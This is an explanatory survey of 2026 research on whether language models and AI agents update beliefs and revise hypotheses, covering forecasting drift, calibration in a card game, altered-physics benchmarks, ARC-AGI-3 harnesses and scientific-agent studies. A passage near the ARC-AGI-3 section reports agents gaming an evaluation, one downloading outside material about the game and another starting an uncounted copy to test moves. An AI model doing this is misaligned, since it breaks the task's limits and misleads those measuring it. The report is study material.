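The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions to accept or reject submitted papers. GPT-4o also estimated the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning. When the models reasoned step by step, β₁ was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions.

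These are effects per step, so they compound. If a model starts at 0.4 on one question and 0.6 on another, five steps at 0.037 widen the gap from 0.20 to 0.24, and five steps at 0.103 widen it to 0.33. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced the average. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

Some of this may reflect a change in wording rather than belief, which would be less worrying. A model may open with cautious phrases and state its view plainly only at the end, and a judge that treats caution as doubt would then report a growing belief. Random errors by the judge are less of a concern, because they can't easily account for 51 positive scores. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to agents, warns that noisy estimates of belief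 distort the result. But simple noise would push β₁ down, because an estimate that is too high by accident will probably be lower the next time.

In forecasting, larger scores were associated with less accurate predictions. At a score of 0.04, the forecasts were worse than answering 0.5 to every question. He et al. did not find this link for the submitted papers. Their experiment also examines how models respond to their own reasoning, not to new outside evidence.

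In repeated games, every move gives a model new evidence about its opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models' beliefs changed in such games with how they ideally should have changed. In the early rounds, the beliefs that the researchers read from the models' internal activations followed Bayes' rule much better than the beliefs the models stated in words. Llama 3.1 70B's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount at first, but by too little as the game went on. Other models showed a similar decline. A model that updates properly in a short test may therefore do worse in a long project. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) proposes checking for this kind of drift in a model's successive predictions, without asking it to state a belief.

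### Learning from an ideal learner's guesses

If models don't update properly by default, training may help. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated traveller who chooses one of three flights in each of five rounds. The model guesses each choice and then sees the right answer.

In one example, a traveller takes the fastest flight, a $750 non-stop, over a slower one-stop flight for $370 and an even slower two-stop flight for $100. The reason could be the speed, the lack of stops or even the high price. In the next round, two flights have one stop each, and the traveller picks the one that is 15 minutes shorter and $80 more expensive. Someone who cared only about speed would always choose it, while someone who cared only about stops would have no preference and might choose it half the time. The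 choice is therefore evidence for speed over stops, by about 2 to 1.

The researchers wrote a program that does this calculation for all 624 possible travellers. They then trained one group of small models on answers from an assistant that already knew the traveller's tastes and was always right. They trained another group on the program's best guesses, many of which were wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the models' accuracy on new flights, in per cent. Random guessing would score 33.

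| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on right answers | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the program's guesses | 57 | 76 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| The program itself | 58 | 81 |

The original Gemma did not improve over four more rounds, and most of the other untrained models improved little. All three models the researchers trained did better when trained on the program's guesses than on the right answers. This is probably because an assistant that knows the answer in round one shows more confidence than the evidence justifies. The program's guesses, even when wrong, are the best possible at that point, so the model can learn from them how much to conclude from a little evidence.

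The skill carried over to other tasks without further training. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37 to 66 per cent at predicting hotel choices, and from 54 to 73 per cent in a simulated web shop with real products. The trained models even did better than the program with human travellers, whose choices didn't always match their stated preferences. Qiu and colleagues trained only models with seven to nine billion weights, and leave open whether larger models or reasoning models would benefit as much.

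### Confidence in a card game

In the card game Eleusis, players try to discover a secret rule about which cards may follow which. In February 2026 Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, published a version that a language model plays alone. It uses 26 secret rules, such as "only red cards" or "alternate between odd and even ranks", and the model plays three rounds with each rule, with the cards in a different order each time.

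On every turn, the model plays a card and is told whether the rule allows it. It then gives its best hypothesis and a confidence from 0 to 10, where 7 means a 70 per cent chance of being right. It can also make an official guess. A round lasts up to 30 turns. The model loses one point for each turn of delay and two for each wrong guess.

This scoring determines how confident a model should be before it guesses. With a probability p of being right, guessing now instead of one turn later saves one point with probability p and loses two with probability 1 − p. Guessing pays if

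p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3

(The calculation leaves out the fact that a wrong guess also provides information, which would lower the threshold a little.)

The benchmark covered 15 model settings, mostly models from the second half of 2025. When models stated 80 per cent confidence, their hypothesis was often right only about 20 per cent of the time. At that rate, a guess loses 1.4 points on average. If their stated confidence had been accurate, 67 per cent would have been enough to justify a guess. Many models guessed at 80 per cent but seldom below it, and this caution partly offset their overconfidence.

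The two GPT-5.2 models were the exception, with stated confidence close to their real success rates. GPT-5.2 Pro was slightly underconfident when it stated 80 or 90 per cent confidence. It found the rule in 97 per cent of rounds and made only 0.13 wrong guesses per round. But after finding the rule, it waited 4.6 turns on average before guessing, so it lost about 4.6 points per round through delay and 0.3 through wrong guesses. It came fifth, behind Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, among others.

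Part of that contrast may arise because the benchmark counts every turn, so a wrong rule that a model keeps for six turns counts six times. A right rule usually ends the round within a turn or two, but GPT-5.2 Pro kept its right rules for longer, which added to its successes. The 20 per cent figure is therefore a fair measure of confidence on a typical turn, but it doesn't mean that four out of five different rules were wrong.

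Models may be overconfident partly because their confidence in a rule reflects how well it fits the cards but not how unlikely it was to begin with. In one round, the rule was that ranks repeat in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had found this pattern but added that odd positions must be spades, even positions must be diamonds and no rank could appear more than twice. The suit conditions fitted every card accepted so far, but the limit on ranks didn't, because the line already held three nines. According to the instructions, rules were usually simple, so such an elaborate rule should have started with a very low probability.

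### When the familiar law is wrong

Unlike the rules in Eleusis, the laws of physics are long established in textbooks. Researchers change these laws in simulations to see how models weigh evidence against something they learned in training. NewtonBench, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues (2026), does this with simulators in which an agent can run experiments.

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a similar benchmark, Synthetic Universes, which pairs each familiar law with an altered one. Gravity, for instance, may weaken with distance as r⁻²·³ instead of r⁻². An agent gets a table of observations with neutral variable names and has to report the law. As of September 2026, only 22 of the 60 planned trials had been graded. All 22 used the same Claude Code agent and only two used an unaltered law, so the individual cases are more informative than any average.

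In one gravity trial, the agent noticed that the orbit itself was turning. Under an inverse-square force, an orbiting body returns to its closest point in the same direction every time. If the force varies as r⁻ᵖ and the orbit is nearly circular, the angle from one closest approach to the next is

360° / √(3 − p)

The orbiting body travels 360° between closest approaches for p = 2 and about 430° for p = 2.3, so with p = 2.3 the closest point moves forward by about 70° on each orbit. Such an observation rules out a familiar law, however high its prior odds, if the law makes the observation almost impossible. The agent rejected the inverse-square law and estimated p at about 2.30.

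In a trial on drag, the force that slows a moving object, the simulated drag grew with speed to the power of 1.6. The agent fitted the exponent itself and got about 1.54, but it reported the familiar law, in which drag is proportional to speed, because that law was simpler.

The agent got the law wrong, but it may not have weighed the evidence badly. A formula with an adjustable exponent always fits at least as well as the same formula with a fixed one, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra freedom. Chauhan proposes that the adjustable formula must make the data more than √N times as probable as the fixed one does, where N is the number of observations. For 100 observations, the threshold is 10 times. Chauhan had not finished this check, and describes the agent's fit in one place as favouring the steeper law and in another as only consistent with it.

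The two laws may also have been hard to tell apart from the observations. The familiar law predicted the rest of the motion, and a new trajectory, closely enough to pass the benchmark's test. The difference would have been easier to see at higher speeds, because doubling the speed doubles the drag under the familiar law and triples it under the altered one.

Chauhan planned a further experiment that could show whether agents keep the familiar law because they resist revising their hypotheses or because the evidence is weak. It would keep the hidden law the same and give agents increasingly revealing data, such as longer stretches of an orbit, to find when they abandon the familiar law. Those runs were also unfinished.

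## Can models work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by experiment?

The strongest models of late 2026 can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by experiment, at least in small games with no element of chance. In spring 2026 the leading models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

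Unlike the agents in the altered-physics trials, which were told to look for a law, ARC-AGI-3 players are not told what to look for.

### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, built 135 games by hand. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of actions with names like ACTION3. It chooses an action and sees the next grid. It has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later ones often add a rule.

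About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A model gets full marks for a level if it needs no more actions than that, fewer marks if it needs more, and none if it fails. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, solving only the first at full efficiency earns 1/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), or 4.76 per cent.

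Every action counts towards the total, including those the player takes just to see what happens, so the player has to choose experiments that are worth the actions they use. The 2-4-6 task hardly required this.

### 160 replays from May 2026

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. To find out why, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded games from the public set, along with the models' reasoning, and described the results in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three recurring kinds of failure.

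The most common failure was to identify what an action did without building a rule from it. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that ACTION3 turned the bucket, and by step 6 that ACTION5 applied the paint. It never combined the two findings, and scored 0.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 thought ls20, a game about combinations of keys, was Breakout, the arcade game about breaking bricks with a ball. Models sometimes based a theory of the whole game on a resemblance in one part of the screen, then wasted actions testing things that only made sense in the familiar game.

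The last kind of failure began when Opus 4.7 solved the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The level could be solved despite this mistake, so it was far from a severe test in Mayo's sense. The second level required the player to match and push shapes, but Opus decided that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

The two models also failed in different ways. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of using it. Opus identified the effect almost at once and cleared a level. When Opus failed, it usually settled on a wrong theory and acted on it confidently. Telling both models to look for refutations might therefore have helped Opus but made GPT-5.5 perform worse.

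GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a separate mode that prompted it to describe its thinking. The explanations come from those later runs, and the score comes from the standard test.

### What the model can remember between moves

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. It also completed five public games that no model had completed before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the testers saw it translate games into algebra and write equations for reflections, which they had not seen a model do before.

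OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this result to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still read its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

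OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the record when it grew too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI also used ARC Prize's game logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve all the games means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person does much worse than that suggests.

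OpenAI has an interest in this account and ran the test itself. ARC Prize answered that it uses one standard set-up, without any company's special features, to keep the comparison fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the two sides disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older interface to OpenAI's models, one that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it had, part of Opus 5's lead in July came from the interface.

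ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface, and the model decides what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's memory features, which for Astra are compaction and hidden reasoning that persists between moves. The table shows Astra's percentage scores on the unpublished games, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

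| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

More reasoning mostly raised scores a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly changed them with the Provider Adapter, perhaps because the model no longer had to repeat its reasoning on every move. In the bottom row, where reasoning effort was set to none, switching to the Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points, even though the model should have had little hidden reasoning to keep. Much of the gain may therefore come from keeping a fuller history of the game.

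The Standard score is better for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter score seems fairer for judging whether a model can revise a hypothesis, because a model can't revise a hypothesis that it forgot after the previous move. The Standard score also measures a useful skill, which is writing down what the model will need later.

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve, but only systems that search by brute force did.

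Other developers have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and GPT-6.2 at 100. These scores are close to Astra's with the Provider Adapter and may well come from that harness, so comparing them with Astra's 62.7 could be misleading.

The same list shows how uneven the ability still is. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, solved 96.5 per cent of the first generation of ARC puzzles, which supply the examples, but scored 2.55 per cent on the games, where it has to produce the evidence itself. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89 per cent on the puzzles and 2.82 per cent on the games. The harness may again account for part of that gap.

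### Astra's notes and tools

Astra's visible notes show some of what it had worked out. In a game called s5i5, where the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms, it wrote plans in a shorthand it had invented. The note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" lists, in order, the planned changes to the mechanisms with colours 8 and 10. Other notes recorded which grid point to click for each operation, or where the player stood on a particular turn and which way it faced.

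Such notes are falsifiable. If a note records that clicking a particular point lengthens a mechanism, the next click there can show that the note is wrong.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find a path, then one for combat and another for the patrols' movements. Without being asked, it also wrote a fourth that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no code or notepad, so Astra's results in this set-up aren't comparable with theirs.

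### A hypothesis written as a program

Other researchers have built harnesses that make a model do deliberately what Astra did in tu93. The agent writes its hypothesis about the game as a program, called an executable world model. (A network may also hold a model of its world in the weights, where it is much harder to inspect.) Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, used the following loop:

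1. The agent writes a program that takes the state of the game and an action, works out the next state, and draws it as a grid.
2. A checking program starts from the first frame of each recorded attempt and feeds in the actions that the agent really took.
3. It compares every predicted frame with the recorded one, cell by cell.
4. If they differ, the agent repairs its program.
5. The agent simplifies the program by replacing special cases with shared rules, and runs the check again.
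6. It searches for a series of actions that wins inside the program, and then plays them in the real game. If a frame differs from the prediction, play stops and the agent goes back to step 4.

Steps 2 to 5 require no game actions, so an agent can reject a bad hypothesis using evidence it has already collected.

The game ft09 shows how a repair can go well or badly. The player clicks on squares to change their colours until they match a pattern. At first, a click moves only the clicked square to the next colour. If s(d) is the colour of square d and c is the clicked square, a program for these levels might be

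new colour of d = next(s(d)) if d = c, otherwise s(d)

On later levels a click can also change nearby squares, and the predicted and recorded frames then disagree at exactly those squares. The agent could add that on this level a click on square 5 also changes squares 4 and 6. That would fit every recorded frame, but it is an ad hoc repair of the kind Popper objected to, because it predicts nothing about a click on square 7. A better one is

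new colour of d = next(s(d)) if d = c or B(c, d), otherwise s(d)

where B(c, d) is true if clicking c also changes d. The agent then has to find out what in the picture determines B. The step of simplifying exists to push it towards repairs like this.

Duhem's problem is milder here than in a laboratory. The recorded frames are exact, so a faulty instrument can't explain a failed prediction. But the agent may still have misread the grid, missed a hidden counter or got the rule wrong.

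### Does the program help?

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested the components of this method by giving the same coding agent four sets of requirements. The first required it to keep a description of the game in words. The second also required a program, the third also required simplifying the program at regular intervals, and the fourth also required checking it by replay. All four versions could run code at any time. Each played the 25 public games once with each of two models at two levels of effort. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

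| Model and effort | Words | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with replay came first in every row. If all four versions were equally good, a given version would come first in all four rows by luck about once in 256 times, so the advantage is probably real. Its size is much less certain. In one game, r11l, the replay version scored only 4.76 per cent with the strongest setting, while the simplified version scored 100. That gap alone moves the average over 25 games by 3.8 points, more than the replay version's lead in two of the four rows. The replay version also received ready-made templates and helper programs, so the replay check may not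 account for all of the advantage.

Requiring the agent to write a program helped little when the program wasn't checked. With GPT-5.5, requiring an unchecked program lowered the score at both levels of effort, perhaps because maintaining a simulator distracted the agent from playing. Simplification lowered the score only in the weakest setting, where the agent may not yet have had a stable model worth simplifying.

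The model and its effort level made more difference than the version. The average over the four versions rose from 34.4 per cent in the top row to 72.5 per cent in the bottom row, while the versions within a row differed by 5 to 14 points.

Rodionov then tried GPT-5.6 Sol in an updated harness. At maximum effort, in the version that only required it to keep a description in words, the model completed all 183 public levels with 10,111 actions, 41 per cent fewer than the combined human baselines. In the version with replay, it needed 7,758 actions but used more than three times the computing resources, by Rodionov's measure. The strongest of the three models could therefore finish every public level without having to write its hypothesis as a program or replay it, though it may have done some of that anyway, since it could still write short scripts.

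Together with OpenAI's figures, this gives four results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same public games:

| Set-up | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Official harness, reasoning discarded | 13.3 |
| Reasoning kept and long records summarised | 38.3 |
| Coding agent, description in words | 96.0 |
| Coding agent, program checked by replay | 98.8 |

Two different teams produced these numbers, and the coding agent had several advantages at once, including persistent files, a way to run code and an extra prompt when it got stuck. Even so, 13 to 99 per cent is a remarkable range for one model. GPT-5.5 also improved, from 0.43 per cent at the time of the 160 replays from May to between 51 and 75 per cent in Rodionov's harness. The public games are easier than the unpublished ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores of 13.3 and 7.8 per cent on the two sets suggest that this explains only a small part of the difference.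 The apparent inability to learn a game in the May replays was probably largely due to the lack of a way to keep a record of it.

### Finding what the hypothesis leaves out

A wrong program can pass every replay check if the agent has never tried the action that would refute it. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) addressed this in *OPINE-World* with two kinds of experiment.

In one kind of test, the agent plans a route to a state in which, according to its program, it should win. If the program is right, the agent completes the level; otherwise the plan fails and the agent gets a counterexample relevant to the goal. Courtis and colleagues call this goal-directed falsification. It is a positive test in Klayman and Ha's terms, and its weakness is that the plan will not include a button the program treats as decoration, so it does not test whether that button does anything.

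The other kind looks for such gaps by counting. For each type of object, action and situation, the system records how often each effect occurred. If effect e occurred C(e) times in n trials, and m effects are possible, it estimates the probability of e as

(C(e) + 1) / (n + m)

Suppose a click on a grey block can either move it or do nothing. If four clicks all moved the block, the system estimates the probability of movement at 5/6. If two moved it and two didn't, the estimate is 1/2. That could be correct in a game of chance, but in a game without chance, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so mixed results mean that the system has not accounted for some difference between the cases. It then looks for a property that separates them, and prioritizes actions that have had mixed effects or that it has rarely tried.

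Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent on its own and 78.4 per cent in this system, which completed 20 of the 25 public games. Without the table of counts, the system scored 58.2 per cent and completed 12. In two of the games it failed without the table, the agent repeated familiar sequences and left the relevant interaction untested. The rule-guessing experiments found the same habit, which the table partly corrected here. Choosing objects at random to explore didn't work nearly as well.

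An accurate program isn't enough to win, however. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared several policies for deciding when to build or repair a program, again with Opus 4.8. The score was 88.49 per cent when the playing agent chose when to request a program, and 83.07 per cent when software started a repair after every failed check, although the automatic repairs produced programs that reproduced the recorded frames much more accurately. Each policy had a single run, so one or two games could account for the gap. There is still good reason to expect one, because an agent can predict every frame without having worked out the goal, and repairing a wrong prediction about a flickering border doesn't bring it closer to winning. With the higher-scoring policy, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on the public games.

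### Public games, exact frames and hidden reasoning

The results for Rodionov's agents, OPINE-World and Tycho all come from the 25 public games. Anyone can play these games online, and OpenAI released both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after the games appeared, so the models may have been trained on them. Rodionov removed the names of the benchmark and the games from everything the agent could read, but a model might still recognise a game from the picture. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one entrant in the benchmark's open competition found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones.

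Agents with access to a computer can also find ways around the experiment. In early versions of Rodionov's harness, one agent apparently downloaded outside material about the game it was playing. Another seems to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without having them counted. Rodionov discarded those results and blocked both workarounds before the runs described here.

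Selecting the better of several attempts can also raise a score. Lehmann and colleagues point out that one rival system reached 98.98 per cent by using another model to replay the games in which it had scored below 80, then keeping the better result. According to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize doesn't check most scores of this kind. Its own tests of Astra mostly avoid these problems because ARC Prize ran them itself and used unpublished games.

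Astra could hardly have beaten the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels without forming correct hypotheses about rules it had never seen, so its result is good evidence that a model can do this. The model revises its hypotheses in its context, or in files that the harness keeps for one game, so it carries nothing over to the next game.

The games also make revision unusually easy. Their rules never change by chance, a single wrongly predicted cell shows that a program is wrong, and a definite goal exists even if the player doesn't know it at first. ARC Prize lists these limits and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. An agent doing scientific research has noisy measurements instead of exact frames, and often no signal that it has finished.

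A high score doesn't show how the model arrived at its hypothesis. It may have tested and dropped several wrong ideas or guessed right the first time. With the Provider Adapter harness, most of the reasoning that could show which happened is hidden even from ARC Prize, which sees the moves and the notes. Hypotheses written as programs leave a better record. Rodionov published the files from his runs, so anyone can replay the recorded moves through a program and check whether its predictions match.

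## Do AI agents revise their theories when doing scientific work?

AI agents doing scientific work sometimes revise their theories, but often don't. In the largest study so far, from April 2026, agents changed a hypothesis after evidence went against it in about a quarter of the runs examined. Experiments on newer models suggest one reason is that models revise readily when told what each hypothesis predicts, but are much worse at working out those predictions themselves.

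### 626 labelled runs

Ríos-García and colleagues built test environments for eight kinds of scientific work. Four mostly require an agent to carry out known steps correctly: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalysis, predicting the properties of materials with machine learning, and operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, requires a search through many possible routes. The other three require the agent to form hypotheses as it identifies the ions in a solution, works out a molecule's structure from its spectra, or infers the layout of a hidden network of resistors from measurements between its terminals.

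The paper's 25,000 runs mainly measure how often the agents succeeded. The findings about revision come from a sample of 626 traces, which are written records of what an agent thought, did and saw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments, and drew arrows between them, for instance from an old hypothesis to its updated version. Software then searched these diagrams for patterns. A hypothesis with no arrow to a test counts as an untested claim, and a result with no arrow to a later step counts as evidence the agent didn't use.

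In 71 per cent of traces, the agent never updated a hypothesis, and in 26 per cent it revised one after a refutation. It left evidence unused in 68 per cent of traces and made an untested claim in 53 per cent. Only 7 per cent contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis. These rates differed a good deal among the three models.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
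|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not taken up | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Untested claim | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| No hypothesis updated | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Revision after refutation | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Contradiction left without repair | 23 | 24 | 8 |

A trace counts towards the 68 per cent if even one result goes unused, so the figure sounds worse than it is. If each result had a 5 per cent chance of going unused, a run with 22 results would have a 68 per cent chance of containing at least one unused result. This may be why Claude, which called the most tools, looks worse on this measure than GPT-OSS. The labelling instructions also treated every reply from a tool as evidence, which would include a message confirming that a file was saved. That could help explain why agents left evidence unused more often in routine work (82 per cent of traces) than in work that required hypotheses (60 per cent).

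The 26 per cent is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored three out of four refutations. It is fairer to compare how often agents revised with how often they left a contradiction unrepaired. Claude revised after a refutation in 41 per cent of traces and left a contradiction unrepaired in 23 per cent, while GPT-4o did the two about equally often. Even these figures may be unreliable, because the paper's appendix is inconsistent. Its table gives the revision rates as 41 and 21 per cent, but the accompanying text gives 4 and 1.

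Three experts checked the labels in 25 of the traces and agreed with Claude 95.7 per cent of the time. But they saw Claude's labels before judging, which makes agreement easier, and some of the traces were Claude's own. An agent may also use a result without mentioning it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought, so a model's written reasoning needn't match what it computes. Ríos-García and colleagues compare the agents with norms from the philosophy of science, not with transcripts of chemists doing the same tasks, and a chemist thinking aloud would also leave some results unmentioned.

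### A molecule that the agent had ruled out

One of the published traces shows a failure under any counting method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule, partly from its proton NMR spectrum, in which hydrogen atoms in different surroundings produce separate signals. A signal's size shows how many hydrogens produce it, and the signal usually has one more line than there are hydrogens on the neighbouring carbon atoms.

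The agent hypothesized that the compound was an isopropyl ester. An isopropyl group has two identical CH₃ groups on one carbon, so the simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogens at 1.46 ppm. The measured spectrum had a signal at almost the same place, 1.43 ppm, but from only three hydrogens. The agent noticed the mismatch and wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, explaining that simulations are approximations.

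Of the five steps set out at the start, the agent completed four: it stated a hypothesis, derived a prediction, ran a test that could fail and registered the conflict. It failed only at the last, revising the hypothesis. Instead it blamed the simulator, a kind of move Duhem described, which would have been reasonable if the signal had been slightly out of place. But the number of hydrogens follows from the structure itself, so no error in the simulator could turn six into three. The agent also listed a four-line signal at 5.05 as key evidence for its answer, but that signal counted against the ester too. Four lines imply three neighbouring hydrogens, whereas an isopropyl group would have six and produce seven lines. The agent had written only about ten messages by then, with a limit of at least 20, so it had time to look for another structure.

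### Continuing a failed run

Ríos-García and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't rely on labels. They gave an agent part of an earlier run, which had either succeeded or failed, and had it continue as if it had taken those steps itself. The agent received either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. Software first repeated the actions in those steps to put the environment in the right state.

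In the machine-learning task, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate. In identifying ions and working out structures, early steps hardly helped, and the rate rose only when the agent inherited nearly the whole run. When the agent inherited nearly the whole of a failed run, success rates were 12 per cent or less in these two domains and 40 per cent or more in the machine-learning task.

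This is better evidence of a failure to revise than the labels are, because it concerns what agents achieved rather than what they wrote. An agent that could recognise a bad line of reasoning should have recovered more often. But in the ion task, each test uses up some of the solution, so an agent that took over late may have had too little left to start again.

### Newer models and a known cause

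Ríos-García and colleagues could not tell exactly where the agents' reasoning went wrong. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, investigated this with artificial organisms whose workings they knew completely. Each organism has 20 genes with invented names, and a hidden network connects them to three visible traits. A single fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, makes the organism ill. The agent can raise, lower or block a gene's activity and observe the traits. It must then name the fault before proposing a treatment.

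Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Sonnet 4.6 both cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus named the right fault in only 55 per cent of them and Sonnet in 35 per cent. An agent can cure an organism without diagnosing it correctly, because changing a gene further along the network can compensate for the fault. Cure rates alone would therefore overstate how well these agents understood the organisms.

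Because Gogleva and colleagues knew the network, they could calculate what any experiment would show under any possible fault. In 53 of the 60 organisms, the available experiments were enough to identify the fault. Across seven models, 24.1 per cent of the agents' experiments could separate the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2 per cent of experiments chosen at random. Models also seldom chose discriminating tests in most of the rule-guessing games. In 91 per cent of diagnosis sessions, the agent still ran at least one discriminating experiment before it decided, but only 30 per cent of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis.

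To find out why, they gave all seven models records of earlier sessions, with less and less help.

| What the model received | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and what each predicts | close to 100 for six of the seven models |
| The full record, the two faults, and what each predicts | 88–100 |
| The full record and the two faults | 51–74 |
| The full record only | 37–77 |

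The models could find the decisive result among about 20 others and drop a hypothesis that it contradicted. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to work out what each fault predicted. The weakest of the five steps here was therefore the second, deriving a prediction, whereas earlier studies had attributed failures to revision. However, the models also had to infer the network on which the predictions depend, which made the task harder. The researchers already knew the network, so a result that was decisive for them may not have been decisive for the models.

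The same models sometimes revised too easily. When the two faults predicted practically the same result, the experiment could not distinguish between them, but the models said so only 30 to 53 per cent of the time. They usually favoured the fault whose prediction was numerically closer to the observed result.

The invented gene names kept the models from relying on what they had learned in training. With real names, models can rely on that knowledge instead of the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edited the data files behind 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. They removed the evidence for the correct answer in some versions and reversed it in others. Claude agents answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 per cent with no data. But they both answered correctly and responded properly to the edits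 in only 41 per cent of cases. A proper response meant changing or qualifying the answer when the evidence was missing and reversing it when the evidence was reversed.

In one run, Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from a data set and asked an agent which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and still chose it, as "the only option left". On ten tasks about particular genes, agents followed the reversed evidence in 58 per cent of runs. This rose to 93 per cent when Zhang and Li hid the gene names, so the agents were able to read the data. It can be reasonable for an agent to keep a well-established fact when one file contradicts it, since a mislabelled file may be more likely than a mistake in every textbook, but the agent should then say that the data contradict its answer.

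Models released since then still leave some explanations untested. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) contains 52 problems, most of them from the records of real laboratories. The agent being tested describes an experiment in ordinary language, and a second agent returns a result from the laboratory's data or from calculations fitted to that data. Solutions taken from the records average 97.8 points out of 100. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 40.2, though a report that misses any core point gets zero.

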